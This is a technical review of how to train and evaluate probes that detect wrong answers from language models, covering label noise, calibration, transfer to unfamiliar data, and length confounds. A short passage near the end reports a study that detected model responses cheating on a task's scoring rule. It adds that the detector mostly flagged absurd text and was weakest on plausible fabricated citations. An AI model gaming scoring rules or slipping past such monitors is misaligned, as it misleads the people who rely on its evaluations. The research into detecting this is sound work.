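The theory of the difference in means gives a rough estimate of how much label errors matter. If random errors flip a share $e$ of the labels in two equal classes, the difference between the class averages shrinks by a factor of $1-2e$. In many dimensions, $n$ labels are then only about as useful as $n(1-2e)^2$ correct ones. On SciQ, 256 labels are as useful as 198 correct ones at the judge's 6% error rate, and about four at ROUGE-1's 44%. Errors in the test labels also limit the measured AUROC. With 6% random errors, even a score that perfectly separated the true classes would have a measured AUROC of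 only 0.94.

Real labelling errors are systematic, which can be worse than random errors. ROUGE-1 penalises wordy answers, so a probe trained on its labels can learn to detect length. If the test labels also come from ROUGE, detecting length raises the probe's measured score. Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Clustered Self-Assessment*, avoided ROUGE for similar reasons and used GPT-4.1 as the judge.

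Judges have biases. When Srey and colleagues had Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite grade 104 claims about books, it marked every one as true, which gave a kappa of zero and left no differences between labels for a probe to learn from. They switched to GPT-5.4-Mini for the longer texts because it agreed with people substantially more often there. This judge received reference evidence for the main set of biographies but not for the other texts, so its labels for the other texts depended on its own knowledge. Poorer labels may therefore explain some of the gap between the biographies and the other texts in the experiment with 64 to 256 claims.

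Checking 50 or 100 of any automatic grader's labels by hand is a sensible precaution, because it can show whether the mistakes follow a pattern. Consistent mistakes do more harm than the same number of random ones.

### Prompts that ask for reasoning

The prompt also affects the labelled data because it changes both the model's answers and its hidden states. Srey and colleagues asked Qwen-3-8B and Gemma-3-12B to give only the final answer, to write one sentence of reasoning first, or to think step by step. On two multiple-choice datasets, the one-sentence prompt generally produced the weakest probes, although the models' answers were no less accurate. The step-by-step prompt produced better probes, which occasionally matched or beat those from the answer-only prompt.

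They suggest that a single sentence of explanation adds stock phrases with little information about correctness, and that averaging over a long text dilutes the useful tokens. Their follow-up tests only partly support this. Averaging over the answer tokens alone improved some hidden-state probes but made several probability-based probes much worse.

The pattern did not hold on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, where reasoning made Gemma both more accurate and easier to probe. Srey and colleagues recommend direct answers as the default, which makes sense for simple factual questions. But for problems the model can only solve by reasoning, a better probe would not justify losing correct answers. In either case, the labelled answers should come from the prompt the application will use.

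### Several answers to the same question

A model that samples its words at random may answer a question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. A label for one attempt is then a noisy measure of whether the model can answer the question. Kadavath and colleagues dealt with this by averaging 30 answers, and Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, use 100. If the true chance of a right answer is $\mu$, the average of $k$ labels has a variance of

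$$\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{k}.$$

For $\mu$ = 0.7, the standard error is 0.46 with one answer, 0.14 with ten and 0.05 with 100.

Yang and colleagues fitted linear probes that estimate $\mu$ from the hidden states of the question, before the model writes anything. They tested labels averaged over 10 and over 100 answers, using the same 7,473 training questions per dataset. The table gives Brier scores, here the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the observed share of correct answers, so lower scores are better.

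| Model | TriviaQA, 10 answers | TriviaQA, 100 answers | GSM8K, 10 answers | GSM8K, 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.112 | 0.110 | 0.037 | 0.036 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.108 | 0.116 | 0.037 | 0.038 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.029 | 0.029 |

Labels made from ten answers per question worked about as well as labels made from 100. For gpt-oss-20b on TriviaQA, ten answers worked clearly better, but this probably reflects variation in the fitting, since noisier labels should not help.

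This result does not mean that ten answers to one question are as useful as answers to ten questions. However many answers the model gives, the question has only one hidden state at its last token. Suppose that $\mu$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. The label's variance is then 1/12 from the differences between questions plus $1/(6k)$ from the sampling. The noise in a fitted direction depends on this total divided by the number of questions, so 1,000 graded answers are worth very different amounts:

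| Questions | Answers per question | Equivalent number of questions with one answer each |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 250 |
| 10 | 100 | 29 |

Each question is 2.5 times as informative with ten answers as with one, and 2.9 times as informative with 100, so the last 90 answers add little. If the model gets most questions either always right or always wrong, even the first ten add little.

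Probes trained on GPQA may have had too few questions. With 348 training questions and 100 answers to each, the rank correlation between the probe's estimates and the model's actual accuracy on new questions was 0.40 for Olmo, 0.21 for gpt-oss and −0.01 for Qwen. On TriviaQA, with 7,473 questions, it was 0.63 or 0.64 for all three. GPQA is also much harder, which may explain part of the difference.

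Collecting more answers per question makes sense when questions with reference answers are scarce but grading is automatic. If a specialist has to read every answer, it is better to use more questions with fewer answers each.

A probe that reads only the question estimates $\mu$, the model's chance of answering that question correctly, while a probe that reads the answer estimates whether that particular answer is correct. Yang and colleagues prove that a question-only probe's Brier score against single answers exceeds its Brier score against $\mu$ by exactly the variance of correctness. For example, if $\mu$ = 0.7, a probe that outputs 0.7 estimates the model's ability perfectly, but its Brier score against single answers is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, because it gives right and wrong attempts the same probability.

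If a probe reads the answer, each attempt should keep its own label, because each has its own hidden states. Repeated sampling also often produces both a right and a wrong answer to the same question, which the difference in means can compare.

### When the model is rarely wrong

Gemma's claims about books are roughly 95% accurate. At that accuracy, a random set of 256 answers contains about 13 wrong ones, and anywhere from 6 to 20 would be unsurprising. Five-fold cross-validation would leave two or three wrong answers in each fold, which is far too few to choose a layer.

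Harder questions would produce more errors, but they are expensive to write and do not stay hard for long. Hager and colleagues mention Humanity's Last Exam, a 2,500-question expert test on which the best models' scores rose from below 10% to over 60% within a year of its release.

Their alternative is to make the model worse, fit the probe on its mistakes, and then apply the probe to the original model. They tried applying dropout, which sets randomly chosen numbers inside the network to zero, to the attention layers. They also tried unlearning, which runs training in reverse, to make the model worse at 11,679 questions from SciQ. The altered model answers easy questions that already have reference answers, so labelling its extra errors takes little work.

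The damage has to be mild, because the probe must still work on the original model's hidden states. In Llama-3.1-8B, the damaged hidden states had an average cosine similarity to the originals of 0.91 at a dropout rate of 4%, but only 0.49 at 24%. Hager and colleagues chose the rate at which the probe's predictions on easy questions varied most, so they needed no difficult questions to choose it. Their rates were between 10 and 16%.

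They fitted the probes on 1,000 easy questions, which each of three models answered with over 90% accuracy. They then tested them on the original models with GPQA and the science and mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, where accuracy ranged from 25 to 68%. For probes that read the hidden state after the answer, the six combinations of model and dataset average as follows:

| Probe fitted on | Brier score | AUROC | ECE |
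|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Model with dropout | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| Model after unlearning | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.24 |

Both methods roughly halved the calibration error and made the ranking slightly worse. Lowering every predicted probability would have a similar effect, and a probe trained on more errors will do that. On these hard questions, the improved probes still had worse Brier scores on average than the 0.25 that comes from assigning 0.5 to every answer. They are more useful when nobody knows how hard the questions will be. On ARC-Easy, a set of grade-school science questions, the average Brier scores were 0.04 for the original probe, 0.06 with dropout and 0.05 with unlearning, all far better than 0.25.

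Training on ambiguity labels was less reliable. Hager and colleagues fitted probes on 1,000 questions labelled as ambiguous or clear. This improved the Brier score in all settings for Llama and Gemma but worsened it in all settings for Phi-4, and it often greatly lowered the AUROC. Recognising an ambiguous question is evidently a different task from recognising a gap in the model's knowledge.

Artificial errors can therefore correct overconfidence when real errors are missing. For ranking answers, there is little reason to use them instead of a probe fitted on the original model.

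### Labels without correctness

Another approach replaces the correctness label with semantic entropy, which measures how much the model's sampled answers to a question vary in meaning. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (Kossen et al., 2024) fits a linear probe to predict this entropy from the hidden states of a single answer. For example, the entropy is 0.33 when nine of ten sampled answers mean the same thing, and 1.09 when the ten split by meaning into groups of four, three and three. The probe learns to separate questions like these, and once fitted, it scores new answers without sampling more answers to the same question.

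Such labels take computing time but no human effort, so making thousands of them is practical. However, they miss errors that the model makes consistently. If the model answers "Lyon" ten times out of ten, the entropy is zero and the training label marks the answer as certain, even though the museum is now in Nantes. The paper still reports that probes trained on these labels predict errors on new data better than probes trained on correctness.

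Cao and colleagues use a richer label, the probability that the model gives its original answer in a multiple-choice question. They build the question by sampling several answers, grouping those that agree in meaning, and listing one answer from each group along with "None of the above". For Qwen2.5-32B on TriviaQA, this probability itself had an AUROC of 0.94 with eight extra samples, compared with 0.84 for semantic entropy. Showing the model the alternatives side by side evidently helps, since asking it whether its single answer was true gave 0.89.

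The label is a number between 0 and 1, and logistic regression can be trained on it with the usual cross-entropy formula. Cao and colleagues fitted a logistic regression probe on about 7,000 TriviaQA questions, with 16 extra samples for each question. On other TriviaQA questions, the probe's Brier score was comparable to that of a probe trained on correctness labels. On a different dataset, Natural Questions, its score was substantially better than that probe's, and also better than the semantic entropy probe's.

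The Brier score disadvantages the semantic entropy probe because that probe estimates the chance that the entropy is high, not the chance that the answer is wrong. Comparing AUROC would be fairer. It is still impressive that a probe with no correctness labels matched one with about 7,000.

One could fit the probe's direction on the sampled labels, then use a small set of correctness labels to choose the layer and convert the probe's score into a probability. Feature-Gaps takes a similar approach but uses contrast pairs instead of sampled labels.

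### From a score to a probability

Bakman and colleagues judge Feature-Gaps only by its ranking. A standard way to turn such a score into a calibrated probability, often called Platt scaling, is a logistic fit with two parameters:

$$p(\text{right}) = \sigma(a\,s + c),$$

where $s$ is the raw reading, higher for answers more likely to be right. The scale $a$ makes the probabilities more or less extreme, and the offset $c$ shifts them all up or down. Both come from minimising the cross-entropy on labelled answers.

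Suppose that 100 labelled answers have only two different readings:

| Reading | Answers | Right | Raw probability $\sigma(s)$ | Actual share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 30 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 50 | 45 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The raw probabilities are too high, with an ECE of 0.11. With two readings and two parameters, the fit can match both shares exactly. The log-odds of 0.60 and 0.90 are 0.405 and 2.197, so

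$$a = \frac{2.197 - 0.405}{5 - 1} = 0.448, \qquad c = 0.405 - 0.448 = -0.043.$$

A new answer with a reading of 3 had a raw probability of 0.95. The fit lowers this to $\sigma(0.448 \times 3 - 0.043) = \sigma(1.30)$, or 0.79. The AUROC on the 100 answers is 0.70 before and after the fit, because a positive $a$ keeps the answers in the same order.

Probes often need this correction. With few labels, a weak penalty lets the fit push the probabilities towards 0 and 1, even if the direction ranks new answers well. A very strong penalty pulls them all towards the overall share of right answers. In Srey and colleagues' experiments, probes given averaged hidden states ranked answers best but still had an ECE of 23 out of 100.

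The readings used to fit $a$ and $c$ should come from directions fitted on other answers, which cross-validation can supply.

A change in the share of right answers also makes the probabilities miscalibrated without affecting the ranking. Suppose extra errors are collected until half of the labelled answers are wrong, but the model is right 95% of the time in use. If right and wrong answers otherwise look the same in both settings, the offset has to rise by ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, to restore calibration. A stated probability of 0.5 then becomes 0.95.

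A score can likewise be well calibrated but nearly useless for ranking. Yang and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B how likely it was to answer each question correctly in SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions. The ECE was 0.55, because the model was confident but only 3% of its answers were right. They then applied isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function instead of the logistic curve. The ECE fell to 0.02, but the rank correlation with actual accuracy was only 0.04. The corrected scores reflected little more than the model's low overall accuracy. A step function is also more flexible than the two-parameter logistic curve, so it is more likely to fit noise when labels are few.

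### Measuring calibration on a small set

Even the two-parameter fit is imprecise with few labels. In the example, 45 of the 50 answers with the higher reading were right. By chance, that count could easily have been 43 or 47, which would have changed the probability for a reading of 3 from 0.79 to 0.75 or 0.83.

Checking the result takes more labels than making the correction, because ECE adds up the absolute gaps in all bins, and chance gaps do not cancel. Take a perfectly calibrated score and ten equal bins, each with about 70% right answers. With 64 test answers, a bin holds six or seven, and the share of right answers in it will typically be 0.14 or 0.15 away from the true value. The expected ECE depends on the size of the test set:

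| Test answers | Expected ECE of a perfectly calibrated score |
|---|---|
| 64 | 0.14 |
| 256 | 0.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.04 |

A perfectly calibrated probe can therefore have an ECE of 0.14 on 64 answers. Using two or three bins reduces the noise but can hide errors that cancel within a bin. The Brier score needs no bins, but it depends on ranking as well as calibration. With 64 labels, one can check with any confidence only whether the average predicted probability matches the overall share of right answers, and even that share has a standard error of about 6 percentage points.

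## Experiments on unfamiliar data

People often want to use a probe on questions without labelled answers. Scores such as perplexity and entropy are alternatives in this setting. They need no labels, so the distinction between familiar and unfamiliar data doesn't apply to them.

### New texts, same kind of question

Bakman and colleagues fitted Feature-Gaps on each of their three datasets and tested each fit on all three. They did the same with SAPLMA, the neural network on hidden states, so each method had three tests on familiar data and six on unfamiliar data. They report that Feature-Gaps generalized better than SAPLMA to unfamiliar datasets. This is plausible because a network fitted on 256 labels can learn which topics the language model tends to get wrong, whereas Feature-Gaps has only three weights and so can learn little of this.

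The test is mild. Scientific papers, Wikipedia passages and stories differ in topic and length, but in all three datasets the model receives a text, a question about it and the same instruction to answer briefly. Context reliance and context comprehension mean the same thing in all three, so the grid provides no evidence about questions without a text. Feature-Gaps also has to beat SAR to be worth using on a new dataset, since SAR needs no labels and has an average PRR of 48.8 on these datasets.

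### From one answer format to another

Srey and colleagues made the change larger by grouping their seven datasets by answer format (short facts, yes-or-no, multiple choice) and moving probes between the groups. Fitting a probe on one dataset and testing it on another gives 42 combinations, of which 10 stay within a group and 32 cross between groups. These are the average AUROCs for Qwen-3-8B:

| Input to the linear probe | New dataset, same group | New dataset, different group |
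|---|---|---|
| Lookback ratios | 82.1 | 54.7 |
| Hidden states averaged over tokens and layers | 79.7 | 64.0 |
| Last token's hidden state, last layer | 79.2 | 60.3 |
| Two measures of how layers differ, plus entropy | 76.0 | 74.6 |
| Ten highest token probabilities at each layer | 67.6 | 55.4 |
| Distance from the hidden states of right answers | 56.1 | 45.8 |
| Entropy alone | 38.9 | 42.1 |

Probes on the strongest inputs perform almost as well on a new dataset with the same answer format. When the answer format is new, the hidden-state probes lose 16 to 19 points and the lookback ratios fall close to chance. The probe on three numbers loses only 1.5 points and moves from fourth place to first.

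Srey and colleagues conclude that structured, compressed features are more robust. The table supports this for the three numbers but not for compression in general. The distances from right answers are also compressed, to a few dozen numbers, but they rank answers worse than chance in a new format, probably because they are measured from right answers in the old dataset.

Even the result for the three numbers needs some caution, because the fitted sign of a single number is unstable. Entropy's AUROC of 42.1 means its sign was often wrong for the new dataset, and probes fitted on one of the layer measures sometimes ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders when they were fitted on different datasets. One of these measures scored higher across groups (66.1) than on familiar data (52.9, averaged over five models). The paper attributes this to unstable signs, not to any benefit from changing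 the dataset. With Gemma-3-12B, hidden states and attention again lost much of their lead, but the order of the other features changed substantially.

The larger probes, the small neural network and the convolutional network, generally did worse than the linear probe on new datasets, presumably because they had fitted more patterns specific to the training dataset.

### From short answers to claims in long texts

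Srey and colleagues then pooled all seven datasets, fitted probes on the roughly 7,000 short answers, and applied them to individual claims in longer texts. The task, the format and the topics all changed at once, and so did the language model that graded the answers. The comparison is with probes fitted on 256 claims from biographies. These AUROCs are averages over Qwen-3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B. "Other texts" are the eight sets from the experiment with 64 to 256 claims:

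| Input | Biographies, fitted on 7,000 short answers | Biographies, fitted on 256 biography claims | Other texts, fitted on 7,000 short answers | Other texts, fitted on 256 biography claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token's hidden state | 55.3 | 72.8 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Lookback ratios | 62.3 | 74.3 | 57.4 | 60.9 |
| Ten highest token probabilities at each layer | 69.5 | 64.1 | 63.4 | 57.5 |
| Three numbers | 71.9 | 72.7 | 64.4 | 62.8 |

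Entropy, used directly without labels, averages 70.5 on the biographies and 65.0 on the other texts, where no probe in the table beats it. The three-number probe comes closest, but entropy is one of its three inputs, so the 7,000 labels seem to have added nothing on those texts. Averaging the predictions of three of the pretrained probes gives 64.9, also no better than entropy.

The scores behind these averages vary widely. The probe on token probabilities reached 80.1 on Qwen's claims about films but only 61.8 on its claims about events. For Gemma, the lookback probe averaged 48.6 on the other texts, slightly worse than guessing. Srey and colleagues describe the pretrained probes as a reusable starting point, not as finished detectors. Even that description seems too favourable for most of the probes, given how well entropy does.

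Pretrained probes can score one model's text using another model's hidden states. Srey and colleagues ran Qwen-3-8B's claims through the smaller Qwen3-4B and scored them with a three-number probe fitted on the smaller model's short answers. The probe averaged 68.7 on the other texts, compared with 68.1 using Qwen-3-8B's own hidden states and probabilities. When Gemma processed the claims instead, the average fell to 64.3. Someone without access to a model's internals can therefore still score its text, though the results depend on which model processes it.

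Braun and colleagues report that their U-Lens score, which multiplies a measure of doubt by entropy, transfers more reliably than supervised estimators. This fits the pattern, since U-Lens uses no correctness labels and cannot be fitted to one dataset. The only supervised method in their main experiments is the honesty-only version of Feature-Gaps, so the finding provides little evidence about how well the three-feature sum transfers.

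### From a science test to other tests

Armstrong and colleagues fitted a direction on 50 multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, a science test, and used it to pick options in other tests. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with picking the option the model considers most probable:

| Test | Direction fitted on | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
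|---|---|---|---|---|
| World history (MMLU) | ARC | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| Chemistry (MMLU) | ARC | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| Physics (MMLU) | ARC | +5.3 | −4.6 | −4.0 |
| HellaSwag | ARC | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| HellaSwag | HellaSwag | +6.4 | −4.7 | −16.4 |
| TruthfulQA | ARC | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

Armstrong and colleagues report these transfer results only for the three smallest of their five models.

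The science direction worked better on history than on physics or chemistry, so topic similarity evidently does not explain how well a direction transfers. One possible reason is that these small models know very little of the physics, which leaves little knowledge for a direction to detect. Their baseline accuracy on physics was 30 to 35%, where guessing gives about 25%. A direction fitted on physics questions would show whether there was any knowledge to detect, but Armstrong and colleagues did not fit one.

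The need for this check is even clearer on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. The ARC direction did badly, but for two of the three models HellaSwag's own direction also did worse than the baseline. Using the ARC direction instead of HellaSwag's own accounts for 10 to 17 points of the loss, and the rest is because the method suits this task poorly.

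Free-form answers were harder still. Armstrong and colleagues had a model answer TriviaQA questions five times each and used the ARC direction to choose one of the five answers. The chosen answer was right 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's single most probable answer. A perfect choice among the five would have been right 46.7% of the time. They attribute the failure to the difference in format between the short ARC options and the generated answers, which are often full sentences of varying length.

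The two settings also differ in that somebody else wrote the wrong options in ARC, while the wrong answers to TriviaQA were probable enough for the model to generate them itself. A direction that detects implausible options may be useless for TriviaQA's wrong answers. It would also help to know how often a random choice among the five answers is right, because the direction may have contained some information but not enough to beat the demanding baseline of choosing the most probable answer.

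### The angles between correctness directions

Armstrong and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for these patterns. They fitted separate directions on ARC, MMLU biology and TruthfulQA, and measured the cosine similarity of each pair in five models. Most cosines were below 0.17 in absolute value, an angle of at least 80 degrees, and the highest was 0.31. They conclude that the models represent different kinds of correctness in nearly independent parts of the hidden state. Orgad and colleagues had suggested something similar after finding that error detectors transfer only between tasks that require similar skills.

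But noise in the fitted directions also lowers the cosine. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the cosines between each fitted direction and the one that unlimited labels would give, then roughly

$$\cos(\text{fitted}_1, \text{fitted}_2) \approx c_1\,c_2\,\cos(\text{true}_1, \text{true}_2).$$

For Qwen-2.5-1.5B with 50 questions, the signal-to-noise ratio implied that about 56% of the direction's squared length was signal ($c^2 = 0.56$). Two directions fitted on separate sets of 50 ARC questions would then have an expected cosine of 0.56, even though both estimate the same true direction. The biology direction was fitted on only 10 to 30 questions. If biology questions are as informative as ARC questions, 20 of them give a $c^2$ of 0.34, and the expected cosine with the ARC direction is at most 0.44.

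On these figures, noise explains much of why the cosines are low, but not all of it. A measured cosine of 0.16 between ARC and biology would correspond to a true cosine of about 0.36. However, this calculation assumes that all 1,536 numbers in the hidden state are equally noisy. If a few were much noisier than the rest, so that the root mean square of the spreads of all the numbers was 1.4 times their average spread, noise would make up 85% of the squared length. Two directions from the same benchmark would then have a cosine of only 0.15, which is as low as the values Armstrong and colleagues found between different benchmarks.

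For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the direction fitted on ARC was 20 points more accurate on biology questions than the direction fitted on biology, even though the cosine between the two was below 0.16. If biology needed a different direction, the ARC direction should not have done so much better. The simpler explanation is that the biology direction was a noisy, poor estimate.

A small cosine between two directions does not rule out useful transfer. Two random directions in 1,536 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.03 in magnitude, so 0.16 is well above chance. How well a direction ranks answers depends on how far apart right and wrong answers lie along it, relative to the spread of activations along it, which the cosine does not measure.

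### Which explanation fits

The low cosines and the failures to transfer may have different causes. Noise in a probe's direction also lowers its AUROC on familiar data, so noise cannot be the main reason that hidden-state probes fitted on about 800 labels each have an AUROC of about 79 on a new dataset in the same format and 60 on one in a different format.

A change of format could do more damage, but only if it changes the difference between right and wrong answers or adds variation along the probe's direction. If the new format only added the same vector to every hidden state, all the probe's scores would shift by the same amount. Its probabilities would then be wrong, but the ranking of answers and the AUROC would stay the same.

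Shortcuts are harder to tell apart from several kinds of correctness. Suppose a hidden state has one number for correctness and another for how cautiously an answer is worded. In dataset A, right answers differ from wrong ones by (1, 2) on average, because right answers there tend to be cautious. In dataset B the difference is (1, −2). A direction fitted on A is (1, 2), and on B it gives right answers an activation that is lower by 3 on average:

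$$(1, 2)\cdot(1, -2) = 1 - 4 = -3.$$

The two directions have a cosine of −0.6 and fail on each other's data, as they would if the model had two conflicting notions of correctness. But fitting on equal amounts of both datasets gives the direction (1, 0), which works on each. TruthfulQA could easily contain such a shortcut. Its true options may often be more cautious than the popular misconceptions they compete with, and the TruthfulQA direction gained around 40 points while the ARC direction gained 5 to 13.

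The existing experiments can't settle the matter because skills, formats and shortcuts usually change together. In Srey and colleagues' groups, for example, moving from trivia to yes-or-no questions changes both the format and the reasoning required. A few fairly cheap experiments would separate the explanations:

- Fit two directions on separate halves of the same benchmark. If their cosine is as low as between benchmarks, noise is enough to explain the angles. Adding labels should then also bring the directions from different benchmarks closer together.
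- Ask the same questions in two formats. SciQ would suit this, because its questions were written as multiple choice but Srey and colleagues used them with free answers. A probe that fails between the two versions fails because of the format.
- Compare right and wrong answers of similar length and wording. A probe that relies on a shortcut should lose much of its AUROC even on familiar questions.
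- Fit one probe on many datasets and test it on one left out. Good results would be evidence for a shared correctness direction, and repeated failure with plenty of labels and a constant format would favour several kinds of correctness.

Srey and colleagues ran a partial version of the last experiment. Their hidden-state probe, fitted on pooled data from seven datasets in three formats, did not work on claims in long texts. But the format changed here too, since the last token of a claim may be in the middle of a paragraph, while the last token of a short answer is at the end.

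The strongest evidence so far is that changing the format or task harms probe performance. Models may also have separate directions for different kinds of correctness, but the evidence for this is much weaker because it comes largely from angles between directions fitted on 50 questions or fewer.

### What a few new labels can repair

A hidden-state probe performs better when fitted on a few labels from the new setting than on thousands from the old one. On Qwen's biographies, the probe fitted on 7,000 short answers had an AUROC of 54.9, while one fitted from scratch on 64 biography claims had an AUROC of 64.8. The 50 TruthfulQA questions similarly improved Armstrong and colleagues' direction.

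Refitting the hidden-state probe with 256 biography claims raised its average AUROC by 17.5 points on biographies but by only 2 points on the other texts. Even after refitting, Llama's probe ranked biography claims worse than plain entropy did.

Probes that take few numbers as input gain less from new labels. With the three numbers as input, a probe fitted on 256 biography claims was only 0.8 points better than one fitted on 7,000 short answers. With the ten highest probabilities at each layer as input, it was 5.4 points worse, probably because 256 labels are too few to fit over 300 weights well.

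If new labels are very scarce, it makes sense to keep most of the old probe and refit only a few numbers. A wrong sign is the easiest fault to correct. If a score has an AUROC of either 0.35 or 0.65 on the new data, depending on its sign, then with 20 wrong and 44 right answers the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.08. Choosing the sign with the higher AUROC on those answers would be a mistake only about 3% of the time. If the share of right answers has changed, the same 64 answers can also be used to correct the offset, and with it the average stated probability.

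Feature-Gaps lends itself to this approach, because one could keep the three directions and layers and refit only the three weights and the offset. Bakman and colleagues did not test it. For an ordinary linear probe, the equivalent is to change the penalty from $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ to

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - w_{\text{old}}\rVert^2,$$

which pulls the weights towards the old probe instead of towards zero. With few new labels, the probe stays close to the old one, and with many it can move away. This helps only if the old direction still contains some of the signal, which is doubtful for the hidden-state probes that scored about 55. Srey and colleagues propose adapting pretrained probes with a few new labels as the next step, but their experiments compare only probes fitted entirely on old data or entirely on new data.

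## Tests of what the scores measure

The failures on unfamiliar data suggest that some probes respond to features that merely accompany errors in their training data. Such a probe can still have a good AUROC on familiar questions. For example, if a model writes more when it gets stuck, the token count alone predicts errors. Researchers have tested for this by controlling for answer length, swapping in another model's hidden states, sorting errors by their cause, and replacing correctness with a different target.

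### Answer length

Braun and colleagues measured the effect of response length in three reasoning models (Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1), which write out their reasoning before they answer. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, covering general knowledge, graduate-level subjects, olympiad mathematics and trivia. Depending on the benchmark, the median wrong response was 1.3 to 4.8 times as long as the median right one. The number of tokens alone had an AUROC of 68.6, almost the same as the 68.8 of the honesty-only version of Feature-Gaps.

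One test measured how well a score predicts errors among responses of similar length. The responses for each model and benchmark were sorted by length into ten equal groups, and the AUROC was calculated within each group and averaged. Suppose a model gives 100 short answers of equal length, 10 of them wrong, and 100 long answers of equal length, 50 of them wrong. Length then has an AUROC of 0.74 over the whole set but 0.50 within each group. A score that depends partly on length likewise loses part of its AUROC within the groups.

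| Score | Correctness labels per benchmark | AUROC, all answers | AUROC, similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 0 | 68.6 | 52.4 |
| TokUR | 0 | 69.6 | 60.2 |
| Feature-Gaps, honesty only | 512 | 68.8 | 63.3 |
| Entropy of the next-token probabilities | 0 | 67.3 | 65.8 |
| Semantic entropy | 0 | 67.8 | 66.0 |
| U-Lens | 0 | 71.1 | 69.3 |
| Difference in means | 512 | 73.2 | 66.9 |
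| Linear probe | 512 | 78.5 | 74.9 |

Feature-Gaps lost 5.5 points and fell behind plain entropy, which needs no labels. TokUR, which adds noise to the model's weights and sums the effect over all tokens, lost 9.4 points. U-Lens, a label-free score that multiplies a measure of doubt by entropy, lost only 1.8 points.

The last two rows are averages from the paper's appendix, which gives results for one random seed. U-Lens scored highest in Braun and colleagues' main comparison. But among answers of similar length, an ordinary linear probe fitted on as many labels as Feature-Gaps beat U-Lens by 5.6 points, so most of what the probe had learned was not length. The probe did worse than U-Lens on benchmarks other than the one it was fitted on.

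A drop in AUROC under length control does not prove that a score is spurious. A model may write more because it is unsure, and then even a perfect uncertainty score would lose some AUROC. The groups are also small. With 512 answers set aside for fitting, each group has about 49, and Gemma 4 gets only about five of those wrong on MMLU-Pro, the general-knowledge benchmark.

Braun and colleagues therefore also varied the length of the reasoning directly. They asked Gemma 4 a set of 24 simple questions, such as what colour snow is, and filled its reasoning with counting ("1, 2, 3, ...") for up to 20,000 tokens before the same answer, checking that this answer remained the model's most probable one. Scores summed over tokens rose steadily, while scores averaged over tokens, such as entropy, fell towards the low value typical of counting. The doubt part of U-Lens changed only a little and then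 levelled off, because it uses a single hidden state at the end of the reasoning.

They did not run this test on Feature-Gaps or on the complete U-Lens score. Padding should lower the complete score too, since it multiplies the doubt reading by average entropy. The score's small loss under length control shows only that natural differences in response length hurt its performance slightly.

### A score built from words of doubt

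The doubt part of U-Lens comes from a vocabulary that Braun and colleagues took from two published word lists. It has 61 words that express uncertainty, such as "ambiguous" and "inconclusive", and 348 that express certainty, such as "doubtless" and "undisputed". A separate text model sorted both sets into four categories: ambiguity, incompleteness, conflicting evidence and general uncertainty.

The next step turns each word into a direction at a middle layer. Write $w_a$ for the row of the output matrix $W$ that gives the logit of word $a$. Let $J$ be the matrix that describes how a small change $\Delta h$ at the middle layer changes the last hidden state on average. The word's logit then changes by about

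$$w_a \cdot (J\,\Delta h) = (J^\top w_a)\cdot \Delta h.$$

The direction for the word is therefore $J^\top w_a$, apart from a fixed rescaling. Estimating $J$ requires about 100 ordinary texts and no labels. For each category, the method averages the directions of the doubt words and subtracts the average direction of the certainty words. It always uses the layer two thirds of the way through the model, so choosing the layer requires no labels either.

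U-Lens must use information beyond the words that express doubt in the model's reasoning. Counting those words directly gave an AUROC of 56 to 63, depending on the model, which was lower than for length. In 77% of Gemma 4's responses, the reasoning contained none of the words, and U-Lens did as well on those responses as on the full set (68.6 and 68.4 with length control).

Braun and colleagues also checked whether a model separates the four categories by itself. For each category, they wrote 12 pairs of questions. The two questions in a pair differed only in whether something was uncertain, and neither contained words of doubt. In one pair, a shipment's handling fee was either £85 or "never recorded". They took the average difference between Qwen3.5's hidden states for the two versions and looked up which words it pointed towards. For missing information these included "cannot" and "unable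 to", and for conflicting sources "controversial" and "contentious". Random directions gave no meaningful words.

However, the categories overlapped. The directions for ambiguity, incompleteness and conflicting evidence had cosine similarities of 0.51 to 0.65 with one another. The direction for general uncertainty pointed to words such as "weird", "bizarre" and "prank", which suggests that it measured how strange a question was. One of the pairs used to derive it included a question about a kitten weighing 9 kilograms.

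In a second experiment, the same authors used this kind of construction to detect responses that cheat on a task's scoring rule. The direction separated cheating from honest responses with an AUROC above 90 in all three models, but its label was misleading because it had learned to detect absurd text, which was common among the cheating responses. The words behind it were "joke", "absurd" and similar words, and it worked worst on plausible fabricated citations.

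### Steering along the directions of doubt

A direction may predict errors without having any effect on what the model does. To look for an effect, Braun and colleagues changed the hidden states of Qwen3.5 while it was working:

$$h' = h + \lambda\,\lVert h\rVert\,u.$$

Here $u$ is one of the four directions, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the push as a share of the hidden state's length. In the examples shown, $\lambda$ ranged from 0.03 to 0.17. They applied the push in layers 32 to 54 of 64, either while the model read the question or during 50 tokens of its reasoning. The model then hesitated and became less confident, even on simple questions.

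This evidence is weaker than it seems. The formula for the directions selects changes that make words of doubt more probable, so moving a hidden state along them should produce doubtful language whether or not the model uses these directions to track its own errors. The evidence also consists of sample outputs from one model, without counts.

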